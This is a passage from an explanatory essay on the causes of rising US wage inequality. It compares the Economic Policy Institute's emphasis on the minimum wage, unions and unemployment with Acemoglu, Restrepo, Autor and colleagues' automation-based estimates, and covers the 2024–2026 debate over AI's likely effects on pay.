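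They corrected for this by using only the variation that came from changes in minimum wage laws. Data from the 1980s alone were useless for this because so few states had changed their laws, but there were many more changes over the next two decades. By this method, the falling minimum explains 30 to 40 percent of the rise in the 50/10 gap for all workers in the 1980s. Women's 50/10 gap grew by nearly 25 log points from 1979 to 1989, and would have grown by 11 to 15 if the real minimum had stayed constant. The minimum had almost no effect on the gap for men.

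Even the smaller effect may partly reflect measurement error. Some workers who earn exactly the minimum report slightly more or less to the CPS, so when the minimum rises, some of their misreported wages appear as raises just above it. Autor and colleagues could not reject the possibility that this accounts for all the spillovers in the CPS, but they did not rule out real spillovers.

EPI has generally relied on larger estimates. The summary of *Raising America's Pay* attributes about two-thirds of the growth in the gap between low- and middle-wage workers to the minimum wage, but the detailed discussion applies that figure only to women. The figure comes from a 2010 draft of a paper by Autor, Manning and Smith, whose abstract calls the effects "almost negligible for males". In the final version, the minimum wage explains at most half of the growth in the gap between women's median and 10th-percentile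 wages from 1979 to 2012.

Mishel and Bivens used another model, by Nicole Fortin, Thomas Lemieux and Neil Lloyd (2021). It attributes 17.1 log points of widening to the minimum wage between 1979 and 1988, when the gap for all workers grew by 16.3 log points. It also finds a large effect on men, whereas Autor and his co-authors found hardly any. Mishel and Bivens cite both studies in support of their figure without mentioning how much they differ. The larger estimate depends on strong spillovers among men, but fewer than 6 percent of men earned the minimum wage or less, so the lower estimate seems safer.

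In EPI's defense, all these estimates compare the actual minimum wage with one that only kept up with prices, and Congress could have raised it more than that. The minimum equaled 52.8 percent of the median full-time wage in 1968, 45.7 percent in 1979 and 33.3 percent in 2017. The effect of policy would be larger if measured against a minimum that rose with typical pay. Even on the lowest estimates, the minimum wage helps explain the turn in the 50/10 gap, which came around the time Congress began raising the minimum again.

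### Unions

Unions reduce inequality among their members by negotiating standard rates for each kind of work, and they raise low and middle wages more than high ones. They can also affect pay at non-union companies. Some employers match union wages to keep their workers from organizing, and union contracts can set a standard that other companies in the industry follow. Because unions historically organized middle-wage workers, especially men, the decline of unions should mostly affect the 90/50 gap.

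Studies from the 1990s estimated that the direct effect of union decline explained about a fifth of the rise in men's wage inequality during the 1980s, and less of the rise among women. Estimates that include effects on non-union workers are higher. Bruce Western and Jake Rosenfeld (2011) used unionization rates in each industry and region to capture these effects. They found that union decline explained a third of the growth in men's wage inequality from 1973 to 2007 and a fifth of the growth among women. In Fortin, Lemieux and Lloyd's model, which also includes spillovers, union decline accounts for 37 percent of the growth in men's 90/50 gap from 1979 to 2017, but only 13 percent of the growth in women's.

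This research compares industries and states, so it can't fully separate the effect of unions on non-union pay from that of prosperity. Non-union pay may be higher and more equal in heavily unionized industries because those industries were prosperous for other reasons, and their prosperity made them easier to organize.

Henry Farber, Daniel Herbst, Ilyana Kuziemko and Suresh Naidu (2021) used Gallup polls to identify union households back to 1936, long before the Current Population Survey recorded membership. Union members at mid-century were disproportionately non-white and less educated. Union households earned roughly 15 to 20 log points more than similar non-union households, a premium that stayed fairly stable for eighty years. The study also examined two times when unions expanded for political reasons, first when collective bargaining was legalized in 1935 and again when the federal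 government supported unions in war industries during the Second World War. Inequality fell more where these events raised membership more. This is the best evidence that unions reduce inequality, though it concerns their growth in the 1930s and 1940s rather than their decline after 1979.

Union decline supports the case against policy only if policy caused the decline. Skeptics say that automation and imports destroyed the factory jobs where unions were strongest, but Mishel and Bivens cite EPI research that attributes only 15 to 20 percent of the decline to shrinking manufacturing employment. Unions also lost ground in construction, supermarkets and hotels, which face little foreign competition. Workers had not lost interest in unions either, since 48 percent of non-union workers in 2017 said they would vote for one, up from about a third in 1977 and 1995. But elections to form a union,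 which covered at least 1 percent of workers each year in the 1950s and 1960s, covered only 0.3 percent a year in the 1980s. In 2016 and 2017, workers or unions accused employers of breaking federal law in 41.5 percent of election campaigns.

This is a good answer to the claim that union jobs simply disappeared, but a weaker one to the possibility that technology and trade gave employers more bargaining power where the jobs remained. A company that can credibly threaten to move a plant abroad can more easily defeat a union. Mishel and Bivens make a similar argument when they write that globalization improved employers' bargaining position.

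### Labor market slack

When unemployment is high, workers have little leverage because they cannot easily find another job, and low-wage workers suffer most. Mishel and Bivens cite estimates by Bivens and Ben Zipperer that a one-percentage-point drop in unemployment raises annual wage growth by 0.5 to 1.5 points at the 10th percentile, 0.4 to 0.9 at the median, and 0.3 to 0.5 at the 90th percentile. High unemployment should therefore widen both the wage gap between the median and the 10th percentile and the gap between the 90th percentile and the median.

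Their figure of 10 percent for the median wage comes from the bottom of these ranges. Unemployment averaged 6.3 percent from 1979 to 2017, 0.8 points above the 5.5 percent they treat as full employment. Multiplying 0.8 by 0.4 and then by 38 years gives a loss of about 12 percent. They reduced this to 10 percent because wages had responded less to unemployment since 2008.

The result depends heavily on the definition of full employment. With an unemployment target of 5 percent instead of 5.5, the estimated loss rises from 10 to 18.3 percent. Economists cannot measure the sustainable unemployment rate to within half a point. The method also assumes that each year of slack lowers real wages permanently. If employers raise prices to cover some of the higher pay in a tight labor market, the real gain is smaller. Mishel and Bivens say the Federal Reserve raised interest rates too readily after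 1979. But the preceding three decades, when unemployment was usually below the estimated sustainable rate, ended in the high inflation that the Fed was trying to stop.

Two periods of low unemployment support the general argument. *Raising America's Pay* reports that from 1995 to 2000, real wages grew 2.1 percent a year at the 10th percentile and 1.5 percent at the median, after falling at both for sixteen years. But Congress raised the minimum wage in 1996 and 1997, and productivity was growing quickly, so unemployment was not the only thing that changed.

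The second came after the pandemic. The Economic Policy Institute notes that wage inequality has declined since 2019, and low-wage workers' pay rose fastest. In *The Unexpected Compression* (2023), David Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew found that low wages grew faster in states with tighter labor markets, and that young workers without a college education had become more likely to leave low-paying employers for better ones. They concluded that employers were competing harder for workers. Low-wage employers can usually pay somewhat less than competition would require because few of their workers quit over small differences in pay, but more workers do so when jobs are plentiful.

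This evidence is easier to interpret than the evidence from the 1990s because the federal minimum wage did not change, although many state minimums did. It also fits the exception Autor made in 2014 for tight labor markets. But prices rose in these years at the fastest rate in four decades, so the episode does not show that the Fed could have kept unemployment this low throughout the period without higher inflation.

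### Adding up the causes

The failure of a technology model doesn't by itself show that policy was responsible. The studies of minimum wages, unions and slack partly address this objection because they measure policy's effects directly. Elsewhere, EPI still argues by elimination. Mishel and Bivens leave 24 percent of the gap between productivity and pay unexplained, but the possible causes they list are all other policies and business practices, such as wage theft and forced arbitration.

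The policy explanation also fits some parts of the wage distribution better than others. The minimum wage cannot explain the 90/50 gap, and EPI does not claim that it does. Mishel and Bivens attribute a third of that gap's growth from 1979 to 2017 (7.7 of 23.2 log points) to weaker unions. Their low-end estimates for unemployment imply about 3 more log points, since a point of labor-market slack lowers the median wage by only 0.1 points a year more than it lowers the 90th-percentile wage. That leaves more than half of the growth to trade, deregulation, technology and other causes. These estimates fall well short of supporting the 2014 claim that policy could explain the entire rise in inequality.

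Adding separate estimates can also count the same loss twice. Mishel and Bivens acknowledge this for outsourcing and powerful buyers, but say that leaving out policies they could not measure probably offsets the double counting. They also argue that the combined effect may exceed the sum, because being unable to join a union hurts a worker more when they also can't find another job.

The overlap among the three largest factors is more serious. Forty percent of the decline in unionization from 1979 to 2017 occurred between 1979 and 1984, a period of deep recession. Mishel and Bivens quote research showing that Paul Volcker, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, saw tight money as a way to restrain union wages. Some of the pay that workers lost in those years could therefore appear under both unemployment and unions. Similarly, imports that closed unionized factories could add to both the union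 and the globalization estimates. Separating these effects would require a model that estimates them jointly, rather than a sum of results from different studies.

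## New estimates of automation and the argument over AI, 2017 to 2026

After 2013, proponents of the technology explanation shifted their case from job counts to the pay of the people who had done those jobs. Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo estimated how much work particular groups of workers had lost to machines and compared this with each group's wage growth. Their 2022 *Econometrica* paper, "Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality," attributes 50 to 70 percent of the changes in the US wage structure since 1980 to falling relative pay among groups that did routine work in rapidly automating industries.

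### Measuring the loss of tasks

Acemoglu and Restrepo kept the central idea of the tasks framework, that machines take over work people used to do. They divided the workforce into 500 groups by education, sex, age, race or ethnicity, and whether workers were born in the United States. For each group they calculated what they call task displacement. In simplified form:

task displacement = the sum, over all industries, of (share of the group's pay earned in the industry) × (how concentrated the group is in routine jobs there, relative to the industry average) × (percentage fall in the industry's labor share due to automation)

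An industry's labor share is the part of its value added that goes to workers. It falls when machines take over tasks, because the income from those tasks then goes to the machines' owners.

Suppose automation reduces the labor share in car manufacturing by 20 percent, and two groups each earn 40 percent of their pay there and the rest in industries without automation. One group is 1.5 times as concentrated in routine jobs as the average car worker, and the other is half as concentrated. The first group loses 12 percent of its tasks (0.4 × 1.5 × 20), and the second loses 4 percent (0.4 × 0.5 × 20). The method assumes that automation affects only routine jobs and, within an industry, affects them at the same rate for every group.

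Workers who lose tasks to automation also compete for other people's jobs, which spreads the wage losses to groups that automation did not affect directly. Acemoglu and Restrepo built a model of these ripple effects, which also explains how automation can change relative wages a great deal while adding little to productivity. An employer saves little by replacing a worker with a machine that is only slightly cheaper, even though the worker still loses the job.

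Acemoglu and Restrepo tested rival explanations by adding measures of union decline, employers' market power, and investment unrelated to automation. The link between lost tasks and lost pay barely changed. This is a serious reply to the claim that the apparent effect of automation is really the effect of weaker unions, but the two are hard to separate, because an industry's labor share would also be expected to fall if employers gained power over their workers. They therefore ran a version that counts only the part of the fall predicted by the spread of robots, specialized machinery, and specialized software. Even this version may not fully separate automation from union decline, since a company may have bought robots partly to weaken its union.

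The objections to the U-shaped curves do not apply to the new method. It does not depend on employment growing at both ends of the wage scale, and it links automation directly to pay, which the earlier work had mostly failed to do. It is less successful on timing, because a comparison of 1980 with 2016 cannot by itself explain why the 50/10 wage gap widened for most of a decade and then stopped widening.

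It also leaves out inequality within groups, and therefore the top 1 percent. *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, a later paper by Acemoglu and Restrepo, estimates that automation accounts for 52 percent of the increase in inequality between groups from 1980 to 2016. If differences between groups made up 60 percent of the total rise in inequality, automation would explain about 31 percent of the total. The true figure might be lower, because the paper also finds that automation made wages more equal within the groups it affected.

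### Automation as a way to take back high pay

That last finding comes from a change in the theory. In the earlier models, competition sets wages. *Automation and Rent Dissipation* allows some workers to earn rents, meaning pay above what they could get elsewhere, and finds that employers aim automation at the jobs with the highest rents.

If a worker earns $30 an hour but could earn only $20 in another job, a machine that does the work for $28 saves the employer $2 an hour and costs the worker $10, the rent in the original wage. The economy is worse off by $8, because it now spends $28 on a task that labor worth $20 elsewhere could have done. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that lost rents account for a fifth of automation's effect on inequality between groups, and that this kind of waste offset 60 to 90 percent of automation's productivity gains.

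Unions are one source of rents, so this result brings the two sides closer together. When a worker loses a well-paid union job to a machine, automation causes the loss, but part of the lost pay is a premium that the union had won. Dividing the loss between technology and institutions is therefore partly a matter of definition.

### EPI's replies

In *The zombie robot argument lurches on* (2017), published by the Economic Policy Institute, Mishel and Bivens had attacked an earlier paper by Acemoglu and Restrepo on industrial robots. They disputed its estimates of job losses and argued that automation could not explain wage stagnation, because wages had stagnated in periods when automation was slower. Productivity and investment grew quickly from the late 1940s to the mid-1970s, when wages rose at about the same rate for everyone, and again in the late 1990s, the best years for wages in a generation.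 They grew more slowly from 1973 to 1995 and after 2002, when most workers' pay stagnated.

They also pointed out that robots are a small part of automation. In the 2017 paper, areas that invested more in other information technology did no worse in employment, and sometimes better. The 2022 study partly addresses this by separating investment in machinery and software that replace workers from other investment.

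The fullest version of the argument is the Economic Policy Institute's *The failure of automation and skill gaps to explain wage suppression*, an appendix to Mishel and Bivens's 2021 report on policy. It adds evidence from what they call the footprints of automation:

| Average annual growth | 1973–95 | 1995–2002 | 2002–07 | 2007–16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor productivity | 1.5% | 3.3% | 2.2% | 1.3% |
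| Computer hardware | 12.9% | 15.6% | 8.0% | 4.8% |
| Software | 16.4% | 16.3% | 6.5% | 4.2% |

This is good evidence against the popular claim that automation accelerated after 2000, but weaker evidence against Acemoglu and Restrepo, whose theory predicts that automation can hurt workers badly while adding little to productivity. The slowdown in hardware and software is harder for them to explain, but those figures include both tools that replace workers and tools that help them. Hardware and software were also both growing very fast from 1973 to 1995, when inequality rose most.

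Both Economic Policy Institute (EPI) replies predate the published 2022 estimate, so neither addresses its measure of task displacement. Bivens and Zipperer returned to the subject in a 2024 EPI report and called direct evidence that technology shifts demand for workers "extremely thin". They did not cite the 2022 paper, which is the most important evidence against that statement.

### How much education still explains

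The older theory of a race between education and technology also explains less of the recent rise in wage inequality, according to three of its leading proponents. In "Extending the Race between Education and Technology", Autor, Goldin and Katz (2020) found that wider pay gaps between education groups explained 75 percent of the rise in US wage inequality from 1980 to 2000, but only 38 percent from 2000 to 2017. They also confirmed the slower growth in demand for graduates that Acemoglu and Autor had noted.

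The Economic Policy Institute (EPI) has made good use of this concession, calculating from their data that demand for graduates grew about 46 percent more slowly from 1999 to 2017 than in the previous two decades. EPI's appendix also updates its earlier comparison of the college wage premium with the 95/50 wage gap. From 2000 to 2019, the premium grew by 0.13 log points a year and the gap by 1.00.

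The same appendix goes beyond its source when it says that roughly 60 percent of the rise in inequality since 1979 occurred within education groups. It cites Autor, Goldin and Katz, whose estimate implies about that share after 2000 but only 25 percent for the two decades before, when inequality grew most.

The appendix also objects that the race model credits technology with the effects of anything else that moves relative wages, such as the minimum wage. Some economists have responded by estimating the causes together. Jonathan Vogel, in "The Race Between Education, Technology, and the Minimum Wage" (2023), brought the minimum wage into the race model. A simple version would be:

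change in premium = (1/σ) × (growth of relative demand − growth of relative supply) − β × (change in the log of the real minimum wage)

Here β measures how strongly a higher minimum wage reduces the premium by raising the pay of workers without degrees. The real minimum wage fell about 30 percent in the 1980s, or 36 log points. If β were 0.1, an illustrative value, this decline would have added 3.6 log points to the premium, and that increase would appear as an effect of technology in a model that omits the minimum wage.

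Daniel Haanwinckel's "Supply, Demand, Institutions, and Firms" (2023) models how schooling, technology and the minimum wage together affect pay when employers have some power to set it. His method could be used to settle the American dispute, but he applied it to Brazil. Such models avoid the double counting that comes from adding up estimates from separate studies, though their results depend on more assumptions about how employers behave.

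### EPI on AI: the problem is employer power

Bivens and Zipperer argued in their 2024 report that the dispute depends mostly on how one thinks labor markets work. In a competitive market, only one wage is consistent with a given level of employment. When a group's pay falls, an economist who assumes competition will look for a shift in supply or demand, and technology is the obvious candidate. But if changing jobs is hard for workers, employers can pay less than competition would require. The same level of employment may then be consistent with a range of wages, and unions or minimum wage laws can move pay within that range.

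They wrote that economists who stress technology "invariably" assume competitive markets. *Automation and Rent Dissipation* is a counterexample. In its model, some workers earn more than the competitive wage, and it still attributes about half of the rise in inequality between groups to automation. Accepting that labor markets are uncompetitive is therefore not enough to show that EPI is right.

The Economic Policy Institute report describes a way for technology to hurt workers without reducing demand for them. An employer can get people to work hard by paying them well, so that they fear losing the job, or by watching them closely. Cheaper surveillance makes close watching more attractive and can lower wages. Trucking companies use onboard monitors, which were first installed to enforce rest rules, to avoid paying drivers for time when the cargo is not moving. But the same devices could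 prove how long drivers wait unpaid at ports. Bivens and Zipperer thought that the Teamsters of the 1950s would have kept the devices out.

Bivens and Zipperer drew another example from the slow recovery after the Great Recession, when hiring software rejected applicants who had been unemployed for more than six months. Some people proposed banning the practice, but Bivens and Zipperer replied that a ban would only have changed who got the few available jobs. They cited a 2014 paper in which Bivens and Shierholz attributed long-term unemployment to weak demand. Long-term unemployment did fall quickly once the economy improved.

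They expected AI to follow the same pattern. In the most optimistic forecasts they considered credible, AI would add about 1 percentage point to annual productivity growth, which had averaged 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019. Productivity would then grow about 2.5 percent a year, no faster than it did in several postwar decades with low unemployment. They concluded that policy specific to AI would do little for workers.

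EPI still held this view two years later. At an event on May 7, 2026, Bivens, Zipperer and their colleague Samantha Sanders discussed what policymakers should do about AI. Shierholz was not listed as a speaker. The Economic Policy Institute's (2026) notes on the event describe the level of alarm about AI's effect on jobs as "pretty low" and treat AI as one more technological shock "until proven otherwise". They recommend better social insurance, easier union organizing and sustained low unemployment.

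The speakers did discuss some measures aimed at AI itself, including a "token tax" on its use and a requirement that data centers benefit the places where they are built. This departs modestly from the 2024 report.

### Steering AI toward new work

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2026), the MIT economists Acemoglu, Autor and Simon Johnson start from the opposite premise, that the kind of technology companies build greatly affects who gains from it. They sort new technologies into five categories by their effect on the value of workers' expertise, and say only one category, technologies that create new tasks requiring new skills, is unambiguously good for workers.

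They illustrate this with imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics. One gives an untrained person exact instructions, which makes a mechanic's training worthless. Another helps trained mechanics diagnose harder faults, but may also let beginners compete with experienced staff. A third teaches mechanics to service spacecraft, a field with almost no existing workers to undercut.

Their history answers EPI's observation that wage growth was once shared even when technology changed fast. More than six in ten workers in 2018 had specialties that did not exist in 1940. Until 1980, new kinds of work appeared across the occupational range, including skilled factory and office jobs. After 1980, much of the new work was professional, technical or managerial, and many workers displaced by machines could not get it. On this account, wages depend on the balance between automation and new tasks, and the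 overall pace of technical change is a poor guide to that balance.

Acemoglu and colleagues think the market produces too little technology that helps workers. Employers can gain by replacing workers who earn rents, even when this lowers productivity. AI developers build what those employers will buy, and many in the field see machines that outperform people at everything as the ultimate goal. They propose nine policy directions, including public investment in AI tools for health care and education, equal taxation of labor and automation, stronger antitrust enforcement, and payment for workers whose expertise trains AI.

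The two camps agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. Both want workers to have a say in how employers use AI, and both worry about surveillance, for much the same reason, because employers who can watch everyone have less need to pay well. A token tax and a tax code that no longer favors software over labor would both weaken employers' incentive to replace workers with software. The camps disagree about what comes first. EPI holds that a stronger labor movement would make most technology safe for workers and that separate AI policies are largely a distraction, while Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson hold that better bargaining cannot restore the value skills lose when machines can do the same work.

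Ride-hailing apps illustrate their point. Once an app could give directions, almost anyone with a car could compete with taxi drivers. Employment of taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose strongly between 2000 and 2018, while their average earnings fell from 67 to 55 percent of the economy-wide average. This kind of loss would not show up in the mix of occupations, whose slow change EPI often cites as evidence that technology is doing little harm. EPI could fairly answer that the drivers had no union contract or wage floor to protect them.

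### The evidence on AI so far

Neither side had strong evidence on AI and wages in 2026. In its notes, the Economic Policy Institute describes direct studies of job losses as "fairly neutral" and suspects some employers of blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. It calls the job market for young college graduates mixed. It also credits AI with about half of US economic growth in 2025, through data center construction and spending by people whose shares had risen. That spending may have supported employment, and therefore wages, while hiding any losses from automation.

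Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson describe promising cases of technology helping workers but have little data on pay. Electrical engineers using an AI assistant from Schneider Electric reportedly halved the time they spent on maintenance reports. The economists expect the tool to raise demand for engineers and electricians, but acknowledge that no data exist to test its effect on wages. In China, a voice tool that let delivery workers with hearing impairments talk to customers closed the gap between their ratings and other drivers'. This made the workers more productive but does not prove that they earned more.

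The absence of clear wage effects only weakly supports EPI's position. Employers take years to reorganize work around a new technology, and an average across the whole workforce can hide large losses in a few occupations.

### Whether the past is a guide

The Economic Policy Institute argues for calm because it found that faster productivity growth went with lower unemployment across twelve business cycles since 1948. Bivens and Zipperer also cite research by Autor and Anna Salomons in which a 1 percent rise in an industry's productivity cut employment there by about 0.1 percent but created more jobs elsewhere, because customers spent the money they saved and other industries bought cheaper supplies.

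That record comes from machines that could do only some tasks well. Displaced workers could move to tasks that computers could not do, and demand for judgment and expertise grew. A system that can do much cognitive work may also do many of the tasks those workers would have moved to. In that case, more spending would still create demand for goods and services, but it would create less demand for human labor.

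Bargaining power has a limit here too. In the earlier example of a worker who earns $30 an hour and could get $20 elsewhere, a stronger union can raise the wage when the employer has no good substitute. If an AI system can do the job for $15, the union can hold the wage at $30 only by restricting how the employer uses the system. Unions have won some such restrictions, including a Writers Guild of America contract that bars Hollywood studios from using AI to undermine writers' credit for their work. But few American workers have a union, and a non-union employer can use the cheaper method to win customers from unionized competitors.

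Acemoglu and colleagues avoid this difficulty mainly by doubting that such systems are near. In February 2026, they argued that AI makes too many mistakes to replace most experts and is more useful as an assistant. AI has advanced quickly since then, and their argument weakens as AI makes fewer mistakes. AI could also lower the pay of ordinary experts without matching the best ones. Their remedy of new tasks has the same weakness, because these tasks raise wages only if people can do them better or more cheaply than machines.

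EPI's speakers said that if they were wrong and AI brought unprecedented job losses, the gains would go to whoever owned the AI and the businesses it made more productive, and "ownership has to be redistributed". Higher minimum wages and stronger unions raise the price of labor that employers still need, while redistributing ownership would give people an income even if employers needed much less labor.
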